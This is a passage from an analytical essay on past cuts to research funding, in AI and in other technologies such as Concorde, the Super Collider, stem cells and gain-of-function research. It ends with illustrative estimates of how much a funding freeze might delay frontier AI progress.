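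Hutchins criticises the committee for considering only what the American government needed, which was mostly translation from Russian. Canada and the European Communities had to publish in several languages, so they had more reason to pay for machine translation. A Canadian program was translating weather forecasts by the late 1970s. Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and later developed SYSTRAN, which the European Commission adopted. One of the garbled samples that ALPAC printed probably came from an early version of SYSTRAN. Hutchins (2010), in *Machine Translation*, dates the wider revival to the 1980s. In the 1990s researchers turned to statistical methods, in which a program learns from large collections of human translations.

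### Mansfield and the end of easy defence money

Most American AI research depended on one funder, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which attached few conditions in the early years. It gave $2.3 million a year to Project MAC, a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and about a third of that went to AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

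In 1969, during the Vietnam War, many Americans were uneasy about the military's influence over universities. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Pentagon to fund basic research only if it had a direct and apparent use in a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA's managers kept asking for practical results.

The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, the three main centres, hardly fell, although people often describe the Mansfield Amendment as a cut to AI. The amendment mainly redirected the research, as researchers had to write more progress reports and justify their work by its military uses. It was only partly responsible for this change. Lawrence Roberts, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1969, had also exposed AI to closer scrutiny by giving it its own budget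 line.

Speech recognition did lose its funding. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech, and he planned to fund five more years after that. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had agreed in advance how to test the programs, and some DARPA managers decided that the effort had failed. The agency cancelled the second five years and did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

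IBM kept working on speech recognition. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach as students at Carnegie Mellon, joined the company in 1975. They left in 1979 for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition less than three years later. The Bakers then founded Dragon Systems, which supported itself with custom projects, simpler products and government contracts. In 1997 it released a dictation program that could recognize continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Two large funders had dropped the work, but the Bakers took their method with them each time.

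### The Lighthill report and British AI

In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, wanted expensive American computers. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, for an outsider's opinion. He charged £491.40 for 39 days' work, according to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020).

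The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's opinion along with other scientists' replies. Lighthill accepted the case for advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and for computer models of the brain and nervous system. Between these two areas he saw a "bridge" category, mostly the building of general-purpose robots, which he thought had achieved very little. Without a successful bridge, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

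One of his technical objections was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program looks for a proof by trying every possible step, and there are ten options each time, every extra step multiplies the number of sequences by ten. A computer ten times faster can therefore look only one step further in the same time.

Money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report, according to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025). But the council had already begun to doubt that British AI was delivering what its researchers had promised, and Agar found that the council gave Lighthill some direction before he started. Edinburgh's department was also in trouble. Its members were quarrelling over administration and access to computers, and the psychologist Richard Gregory had left in 1970 for a new laboratory in Bristol, funded by the Medical Research Council. Another leading member, Christopher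 Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill and moved to Sussex in 1974, where he did important work on computer vision. The department's director, Donald Michie, defended its research and asked for more money. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie called the result a "shotgun divorce" between those who studied the mind and those who built useful systems.

The loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but in 1982 he co-wrote a report recommending a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill replied that his own report had helped AI there to flourish by allowing the university to reorganise the work.

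Large sums returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which put about £350 million into advanced computing over five years, some £200 million of it from the government. AI was one of its main parts. Ministers were responding largely to Japan's plan to build a "fifth generation" of intelligent computers. Georghiou, who helped write the programme's official evaluation, recounts in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that a House of Lords committee went back to that evaluation when it reviewed Britain's prospects in AI.

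### Strategic Computing and the Lisp machines

Japan's plan also alarmed the US government. Between 1983 and 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to produce machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The army was to get a driverless vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the navy a system to help manage battles. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell the program's history in *Strategic Computing* (2002).

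Roland and Shiman argue that DARPA never managed to connect the separate technologies as it had planned. The vehicle followed a road at about walking pace in 1985, but it was far from ready to scout a battlefield, and DARPA ended that project a few years later. In 1987 the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took charge of the agency's computing office. He doubted that AI was ready for so much money and cut its funding sharply. The programme shifted its emphasis to faster computers with many processors working at once. DARPA was still funding speech research in the late 1990s.

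Part of the AI business was losing its private customers at about the same time. Several companies sold computers built specially to run Lisp, a programming language that John McCarthy designed for AI in the late 1950s. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough, and the market for these Lisp machines collapsed. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and its larger rival Symbolics followed in 1993.

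Many customers had bought these computers to run expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Expert systems had disappointed many of their users, partly because a small change in knowledge or practice could make them useless. Still, the National Research Council reports that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use in the late 1990s, and that the North American market for them was worth roughly $250 million. This is some evidence that a crash would not end AI, since people kept using the software on cheaper computers after the companies that sold the original hardware failed.

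### Did a book kill neural networks?

A neural network is a set of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Today's frontier models are very large neural networks. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed an early type called the perceptron with US Navy funding. The simplest version multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

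In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed what perceptrons cannot do. In the best-known example, a perceptron receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Its weights are *a* and *b*, and its threshold is *t*.

1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer should be 0, so *t* cannot be negative.
2. When only one input is 1, the total is *a* or *b* and the answer should be 1, so both *a* and *b* must be greater than *t*.
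3. When both inputs are 1, the total is *a* + *b*, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The perceptron answers 1, but the correct answer is 0.

No choice of weights solves the problem. Adding a layer of units would solve it, but researchers had no widely known way to train the extra layer, and Minsky and Papert suspected that work on more layers would be unproductive.

In a 1996 history based partly on interviews with the people involved, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran questioned the usual account that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* persuaded funders to abandon neural networks for more than a decade. The book's main criticisms had circulated for years before it appeared. Rosenblatt's supporters already knew that simple perceptrons were limited, and they had made little progress in training more complicated ones. Several groups had already left the field. One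 of them, led by Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute, turned to Shakey, a DARPA-funded robot that reasoned with explicit symbols.

Olazaran's account suggests that the book was more a convenient justification for the decline than its cause. Funders had a competing approach that seemed to be doing better and was well suited to digital computers. The book probably did make it harder for neural network researchers to regain funding later, since a sceptical official could point to a mathematical proof, even though the proof did not cover networks with more layers.

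### How the research survived

Neural network research never stopped completely. Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese public broadcaster NHK, published a network for recognising visual patterns in 1980. Modern image-recognition networks have a similar layered design. Teuvo Kohonen continued his research in Finland, as did Stephen Grossberg in the United States. None of them needed much money, because a researcher could develop the mathematics on paper and test small networks on an ordinary university computer.

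Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate under Longuet-Higgins at Edinburgh in 1972, the year Lighthill wrote his report. He found little support in Britain afterwards and moved to California, where he joined a group whose funders included the US Navy and a private foundation. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which made networks with several layers practical to train by working out how much each connection contributed to an error.

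Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Interest in neural networks faded again in the 1990s, when other methods did better on many tasks. In 2004 the institute began funding a small programme led by Hinton, whose members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The programme's budget was reportedly well under a million dollars a year, and much of it went to meetings where researchers exchanged ideas.

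In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Their network put the right label among its top five guesses for about 85% of the pictures, compared with 74% for the next best team. They had trained it in less than a week on two Nvidia graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Nvidia had designed the cards for video games, so players had in effect paid to develop the hardware. The Canadian grants kept the researchers together until this hardware was good enough, but could never have paid to develop it.

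### Did the cuts cause the slow progress?

Funders usually leave a field when progress has already slowed, so slow progress afterwards does not prove that the funding cut caused it. Suppose a translation program improves by ten points a year on some test until the easy gains run out, and then by two points a year. The sponsors halve the budget, and the improvement falls to one point a year. Someone who compares the best years with the years after the cut will blame the sponsors for the whole nine-point drop, although eight of those points were lost before the cut.

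Places that kept their funding also made slow progress, which suggests that the problems were simply hard. Researchers in Europe and Japan continued with machine translation after 1966 but did not produce a good general-purpose translator for decades. American laboratories kept most of their AI money after the Lighthill report but had no useful general-purpose robot by the time Alvey began. Both comparisons are imperfect. The United States had been a leading funder of machine translation, so its withdrawal may have slowed research elsewhere. American officials also became more sceptical of AI in the 1970s, so their laboratories were not entirely spared.

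A funding cut is more likely to have delayed speech recognition, because HARPY had made real progress when DARPA cancelled the next stage. But slow computers were also a serious obstacle. The Bakers' program at IBM took about an hour to decode one spoken sentence. If the sentence took five seconds to say, the program needed to run 720 times faster to keep up with the speaker. If computer speed doubled every two years, that would take about 19 years, or until the late 1990s, when Dragon released its product. This calculation is crude because better methods also reduce the work, but another $15 million for speech research would have done little to make computers faster.

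The earlier funding cuts may therefore have only briefly delayed the technologies people eventually used. They did more damage to particular laboratories and the careers of people who worked there, and they influenced which country led.

### What is different in 2026

The old programmes were tiny by today's standards. The table converts their funding into approximate 2026 dollars using consumer prices and compares it with Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which was about $108 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

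| Programme | Original cost | In 2026 dollars | Anthropic would spend this in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech research, 1971–76 | $15 million | About $100 million | 1 day |
| US machine translation, to 1965 | $20 million | About $220 million | 2 days |
| Alvey, 1983–88 | £350 million | About $1.5 billion | 2 weeks |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | $1 billion | About $2.8 billion | Less than 4 weeks |

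AI depends more on money in some respects than it did in 1973. A small grant could sustain neural network research when a thousand dollars' worth of graphics cards was enough to beat every competitor. Researchers today could still develop new ideas on a small budget, but they could not test them in a frontier model. They also could not rely on the video game market to fund the next generation of hardware, because AI developers have become the main customers for the most advanced chips. A deep cut in AI spending would leave chipmakers with less money to improve those chips.

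No single funder now has the power that DARPA or the Science Research Council once had. Each agency could end a line of research in its country almost on its own, because the researchers had little to sell. Leading AI companies now earn billions of dollars from customers, and ending government grants would hardly affect that income.

Progress is also fast now, whereas the earlier funders withdrew when their money seemed to be achieving little. Halving a field's budget delays progress very little if the field is stuck, but would probably delay it much more if extra compute still brings better machines. A cut like the earlier ones may therefore slow AI more now than it did then. Fast progress also makes funders less willing to withdraw.

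Fear of a foreign rival helped end two of the earlier funding cuts. Britain returned to AI about ten years after Lighthill, and DARPA resumed large-scale speech research about eight years after cancelling it, in both cases after Japan had announced its plan. An American government that cut AI funding in 2026 would already have China to worry about, and would probably struggle to keep the cuts in place for even eight years.

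## What happened when other technologies lost their funding

The officials who cut funding for AI research in earlier decades had mostly stopped expecting much from it. Politicians have refused to fund other technologies because they thought the work itself was harmful or wrong, which is closer to what a campaign against AI would involve. Four American cases help test whether someone else replaces the money. In each, the people doing the work relied on federal money or expected it, and then the government refused some or all of it.

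### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the government would help American companies develop an airliner that could fly faster than sound. Britain and France had signed a treaty the previous November to build their own, Concorde, and Pan American Airways had just taken options to buy Concordes. Boeing won the American design competition at the end of 1966. Its aircraft would carry more than 250 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound, compared with about 100 at twice the speed of sound for Concorde.

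Richard Nixon made the inevitability claim almost word for word when he renewed federal support for the supersonic airliner in September 1969. He said such planes were going to be built, and the question was whether people would fly in American ones or those of other nations.

Many Americans objected to the noise. A supersonic aircraft produces a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency had air force jets make about eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Other critics feared damage to the ozone layer. Economists who agreed on little else, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, opposed the subsidy. Friedman reasoned that if the aircraft was worth building, Boeing could build it profitably without public money.

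The House of Representatives voted on 18 March 1971 to stop funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, and the Senate agreed six days later by 51 votes to 46. The government had spent roughly $1 billion, and Boeing had not finished a prototype. No private investor took over the government's share.

The British and French governments kept paying for Concorde. British ministers wanted to leave the project in 1964, but the treaty had no exit clause and they feared France would claim heavy damages. By the time Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976, Pan American and most other airlines had given up their options to buy it, fuel prices had risen steeply, and American regulators had banned civil supersonic flights over land. Only 14 Concordes entered regular service, all with British Airways and Air France, and the two governments never recovered what they had spent on development. The Soviet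 Union's supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, carried passengers for about seven months.

Nixon was right that somebody would build a supersonic airliner, but very few people ever flew in one. Congress's vote to end funding probably had little to do with this, since Boeing's larger aircraft would have faced the same noise rules and fuel prices. Concorde's survival is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to defund AI, because two governments paid for an unprofitable aircraft for years out of national pride and fear of a lawsuit.

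Private money has since begun to return. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025. That June, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

Physicists study the smallest parts of matter by smashing protons together. The more energy a collision has, the heavier the particles it can create. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned underground ring 87 kilometres around near Waxahachie, Texas, that would produce collisions of 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV). One of its main purposes was to look for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in 1964 to help explain why other particles have mass.

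Congress objected to the collider's price, and hardly any members thought it was dangerous. The estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, and many members had just won election on promises to reduce the deficit. Foreign governments contributed much less than the Americans had hoped. In October 1993 the House voted against the project by 282 to 143, and Congress ended it. The builders had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 22 kilometres of tunnel.

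CERN, a laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly, had been planning its own proton collider since the mid-1980s. Its member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994. CERN saved money by putting it in a 27-kilometre tunnel dug for an earlier machine. The US government, which had just refused to pay for a collider in Texas, agreed to contribute $531 million to CERN's, and many American physicists joined the experiments. CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012.

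The Texas collider's planners had hoped to finish around 1999, and the Clinton administration proposed extending the schedule by about three years. If physicists had needed three years of collisions, they would have found the Higgs boson between 2002 and 2005, seven to ten years before CERN did. This assumes no further delays, which is optimistic for a project whose cost had more than doubled. CERN lost over a year to a magnet failure in 2008.

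The discovery therefore came later and in another country. But the European collider was designed for 14 TeV, and more than thirty years after the vote, no machine has reached even half the collision energy planned in Texas. CERN's members paid for the collider they wanted and could afford. A substitute funder for AI might likewise pay for something smaller than the first funder had planned.

### Embryonic stem cells

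In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue in the body. He used money from a company, Geron, because Congress had banned federal funding for research that destroyed human embryos. The Clinton administration later found a way around the ban and invited applications, but left office before awarding any grants.

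On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced a compromise on funding for embryonic stem cell research. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001), federal money could support research on more than 60 existing stem cell lines, each a population of cells descended from a single embryo, but not on lines from newly destroyed embryos. States, companies and donors could still fund either kind of research. The policy brought new federal money as well as limits, but scientists had expected better terms, and many of the approved lines turned out to be contaminated with mouse cells.

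*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measures the effect by estimating what American scientists would have done under a more generous policy. It counts the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. It does the same for about 50 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Research on RNA interference also took off in the United States in 1998, and scientists thought it similarly important, but no government restricted it.

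Suppose, as an invented example, that before the policy Americans and foreigners both published 50 papers a year in each field. Some years later, Americans publish 60 papers on stem cells and foreigners 120, a ratio of 0.5. In RNA interference, Americans publish 90 and foreigners 100, a ratio of 0.9. American stem cell research has grown, but it is at 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the level we would expect from the other field, a shortfall of 44%. Dividing by the second ratio removes the effect of changes common to both fields, such as the rise of Chinese science.

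| Period | Shortfall in American follow-on research |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–03 | 59% |
| 2004–07 | 29% |

By 2007 the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Furman and colleagues estimate that American research was 35–40% below the expected level over the whole period. They caution that uncertainty about the rules may have discouraged scientists as much as the rules themselves, since the fall began in the year of the announcement. The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. Compared with research on adult and animal stem cells, American work fell clearly behind only in 2002 and 2003. The researchers trust that comparison less because many laboratories used both kinds of cell, so the policy could have affected both kinds of research.

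The recovery began in 2004 and was strongest at elite universities, which could find other money. Harvard's Stem Cell Institute had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists had to keep embryonic work physically separate from anything that federal grants paid for, and some ran two laboratories. Less prestigious institutions recovered only partly. Americans with foreign co-authors also did better after 2001 than those without.

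The most famous replacement money came from California, where voters approved Proposition 71 in November 2004. The Los Angeles Times (2004) described the measure as a deliberate repudiation of Bush's limits. It authorised $3 billion over ten years, and Oransky reported in *The Scientist* the next day that $300 million a year was about twelve times federal spending on embryonic stem cells. But opponents sued, and California could not sell the main bonds until 2007. New Jersey was the first state to award research grants, in December 2005. State money therefore came too late to explain why the recovery started, though it probably helped to sustain it.

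California's replacement funding also outlasted Bush's limits. President Barack Obama lifted them in March 2009, but Californians narrowly approved another $5.5 billion for their institute in 2020, according to Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*. The federal position may change again. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, said in January 2026 that it would ask for comments on reducing reliance on embryonic stem cells, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research*.

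Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect on American output up to 2010. Their result differs from the first study's largely because of timing. Of the 1,847 papers they counted, only 42, or about 2%, appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early fall would barely change the total.

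Their figures are more useful for comparing a limit on funding with a restrictive law. They classified other countries' policies on embryonic stem cells as flexible or constrained. In the constrained countries, such research was typically illegal.

| Where the authors worked | Share of embryonic stem cell papers | Share of RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|
| United States (limits on federal money) | 34% | 34% |
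| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 37% |
| Countries with constrained policies | 11% | 25% |

The United States had the same share of stem cell research as of the other field, while the constrained countries' share of stem cell research was less than half their share of the other field. Some of those countries may also have had fewer willing scientists, so their stricter laws may not explain the whole gap. Still, this is good evidence that withholding one government's money restrains researchers less than forbidding the work does.

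The limits did have some effect on the creation of new stem cell lines, which Bush most wanted to discourage. Americans' share of that work fell by about 6% relative to their share of the whole field. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people in the field saw American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. Money for AI might move to other countries in the same way if one leading country withdrew.

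Some researchers found a way to avoid using embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi, in Japan, turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, and the following year teams in Japan and Wisconsin did the same with human cells. Yamanaka has said that he wanted an alternative to destroying embryos. Nobody can show that funding limits made the discovery happen sooner, since scientific interest was great anyway. But the discovery did more to settle the moral dispute than the limits or California's money did.

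### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property. The controversial experiments are those that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with American funding, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. Supporters hoped such work would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared an altered virus would escape.

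In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu. That October the White House stopped new federal money for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It also asked scientists with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted about ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such experiments. Reviewers then approved further work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the approvals became public in 2019.

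No large private or foreign funder is known to have taken over the paused experiments, perhaps because there was no product to sell and everyone expected federal money to return. Scientists in other countries could continue with their own governments' money. It was also unclear which research the pause covered. In 2016 NIH officials decided that it did not cover a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. People still argue about whether that decision was right.

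In May 2025, President Trump went further and ordered agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. He gave the officials 120 days, but they took more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) then declared that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", although the policy mainly controls federal money.

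The new federal policy on gain-of-function research bans funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that make a pathogen more transmissible or recreate an extinct one. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy can apply to any biological agent, while earlier rules mostly relied on lists of particular pathogens. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

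In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson praised the bans and the decision to have reviewers judge uncertain cases, since no list could cover everything. Others thought the wording too vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, as reported in Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Forty projects the government suspended in 2025 remained suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. If the critics are right, the order has stopped much useful research as well as dangerous research.

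The government would need a new law to restrict private funding directly. But universities that take federal life sciences money must now also monitor certain research that others pay for, Mondaq reports. A funder can therefore influence research it doesn't pay for if the recipient depends on its grants for other work.

### What the four cases have in common

| Technology | Main funder | Substitute funder | Commercial value | Result |
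|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | US government | None for Boeing; Britain, France and the Soviet Union funded their own | Low, as Concorde's losses later showed | Boeing's project halted; a few aircraft flew abroad |
| Super Collider | US government | None for the Texas machine; CERN's members built a smaller one | Very little directly | Higgs discovery delayed and moved abroad; highest-energy collisions halted |
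| Embryonic stem cells | US government, as scientists had expected | Donors, companies, American states, foreign governments | High hopes but few early products | Delay of a few years; some work moved or changed method |
| Gain-of-function research | US government | No large one known | Very little | Delay for some projects after 2014; effect of the 2025 order still unclear |

No new funder simply took over paying for the same project in any of the four cases. The supersonic airliner and the collider had foreign rivals that were already at work when Congress voted. Embryonic stem cell research came closest to having its funding replaced, and it was cheap enough for donors to support. The research grants that the Harvard institute began paying in 2005 totaled less than $2 million, whereas replacing the funding for Boeing's airliner or the collider would have taken billions.

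Frontier AI combines features that appeared separately in these cases. It is far more expensive than the collider, so few people could replace its main funders. But investors expect large profits from it, as donors and states expected cures from stem cells, and foreign developers are already working on it. The four cases therefore don't clearly show whether a substitute would appear, but they suggest looking at who already has a competing project and who wants the result badly enough to pay for it.

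### Wider collections of restraint

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, looked for restraint across a much larger number of technologies in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He collected examples of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought their development inevitable. He sorted them by the apparent cause of the restraint.

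Some of his delays had nothing to do with danger. The flying shuttle, a simple device for passing thread across a loom, was introduced in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Other cases involved a deliberate choice. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons designed to spread "death dust". Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got beyond a proposal. Maas also counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Those abandoned programmes complicate the Mechanize founders' use of nuclear weapons as an example of a technology people could not resist. However, some of those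 states could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, so they had less need of their own.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower criterion. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money does not qualify. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three cases in detail. The estimates of forgone value come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

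| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and public opposition |
| Human challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards |

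Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but for decades climate scientists treated research on it as taboo. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Opponents blocked small outdoor experiments and then cited the lack of evidence that the technique was safe.

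Opposition held back solar geoengineering research more than a lack of money did. Harvard researchers had private donations for a balloon experiment in Sweden, but postponed it in 2021 after Sámi representatives and environmental groups objected, and abandoned the project in 2024. The taboo against such research has since weakened further. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor tests.

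Governments restricted nuclear power by law. Italy banned it after a referendum. In the United States, AI Impacts says, safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Until around 1970, construction costs had fallen with each doubling of capacity, but once companies built fewer plants, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also deterred American utilities from building plants in the 1970s, so regulation was probably not the only cause of the decline. Investors withheld money from nuclear power mostly because they expected to lose it.

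In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers so they can test a vaccine without waiting for people to catch the disease. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but no company ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Even a company with plenty of money could not proceed without approval from an ethics board, whose members could expect blame if a volunteer died but little credit if a vaccine arrived early.

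So a shortage of money did not initially stop any of the three technologies. In the nuclear case the shortage resulted from regulation, and in the other two cases money played little part. These examples support the view that people can hold back a valuable technology, but they are weak evidence that withholding funds is a way to do it. They fit better with the stem cell figures, in which countries with restrictive laws fell much further behind than the United States did.

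It is also uncertain how strongly anyone was tempted, which AI Impacts considers the main reason to doubt its own examples. If a vaccine had arrived a month earlier, most of the benefit would have gone to the public, and the manufacturer might have earned little extra. An AI developer can charge customers for much of what its models do, so it has a stronger reason to continue.

Maas likewise doubts that AI resembles the technologies people gave up most easily. Those often took a long time to develop, with no certainty of success and nothing to sell in the meantime, and sometimes a single institution controlled the work. The supersonic airliner and the Texas collider fit this description well. AI companies already sell their models while they develop the next ones, and several of them compete, so a single decision is less likely to end the work the way a vote in Congress ended each of those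 projects.

### Forgotten projects and bad ideas

People who judge from memory probably underestimate how often technologies are abandoned, because nuclear weapons are easier to recall than weapons that were never built. Maas adds that secret projects may have left no public record, and that historians may wrongly assume an abandoned technology could never have worked.

Lists of technologies that people chose not to pursue can have the opposite fault, because some of the abandoned projects were bad ideas. One of Maas's examples is Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off hundreds of millions of copper needles in orbit. Astronomers protested, but the US military released the needles in 1963 and they worked. The military then lost interest because communications satellites did the job better. Maas also lists DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which the agency wound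 down after disappointing results. Neither project seems to have been something people badly wanted but held back from.

The two errors can cancel out. Suppose that governments and companies seriously considered 200 risky technologies, built 150 and abandoned 50. If people remember 90% of the built ones and 20% of the abandoned ones, they will recall 135 built and 10 abandoned. They will think that about 7% were abandoned, when the true figure is 25%. Now suppose that 40 of the 50 abandoned technologies would never have worked or paid for themselves. Then only 10 of the 160 worthwhile technologies were abandoned, or about 6%, so the 7% estimate would be nearly right by accident.

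Nobody knows the real proportions, and a longer list would not help unless someone also checked whether each project had been worthwhile. It would be better to collect proposals from a particular period, before anyone knew which would succeed, and follow all of them. Researchers could ask engineers to estimate each technology's feasibility and value without telling them its outcome.

When one country stops funding a technology and another builds it, we can sometimes see what the first country gave up. Judging by Concorde, Americans gave up rather little when Congress refused to fund Boeing's supersonic airliner. CERN found the Higgs boson with a large proton collider, so Congress did give up something physicists wanted when it cancelled its American counterpart. No country has tried large-scale geoengineering, so estimates of what the world has forgone will remain speculative until one does.

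## How much delay a funding cut would buy

Limits on federal money held American stem cell research back for a few years, and Congress's vote against the Texas collider probably delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson by seven to ten years. Neither figure carries over to AI, because a funding cut directly reduces only developers' budgets, and more capable models also come from cheaper chips and better methods. The length of the delay depends on how much chips and methods keep improving despite the cut. The calculations below assume that no substitute funder appears.

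### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer's methods achieve with each operation. A developer that doubles its chips and finds a method needing a third of the calculation has six times the effective compute. Physical compute is spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* forecasts AI from the same inputs: investment, hardware efficiency and algorithmic progress. Multiplying their yearly growth factors gives the yearly growth factor of effective compute.

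Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year spending grows by a factor of 2.5, compute per dollar by a factor of 1.35 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. Effective compute then grows about tenfold a year. If *g* is the yearly growth factor, a thousandfold gain takes log 1,000 ÷ log *g* years.

| What happens | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
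| All three inputs keep growing | 2.5 × 1.35 × 3 ≈ 10.1 | 3.0 years |
| Spending is frozen | 1.35 × 3 ≈ 4.1 | 4.9 years |
| Spending is frozen and research slows | 1.35 × 1.7 ≈ 2.3 | 8.3 years |

Research slows in the last row because a frozen budget pays for fewer experiments than researchers had planned. The freeze therefore delays the gain by two years to more than five, depending on the extent to which better methods require more compute.

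### Why a one-time cut does little

If a developer lost half its compute overnight and all three inputs then grew as before, the delay would be log 2 ÷ log 10.1, or 0.3 years (under four months). Losing 90% would set the developer back only about a year. A freeze causes a longer delay because the gap between planned and actual compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year the freeze lasts.

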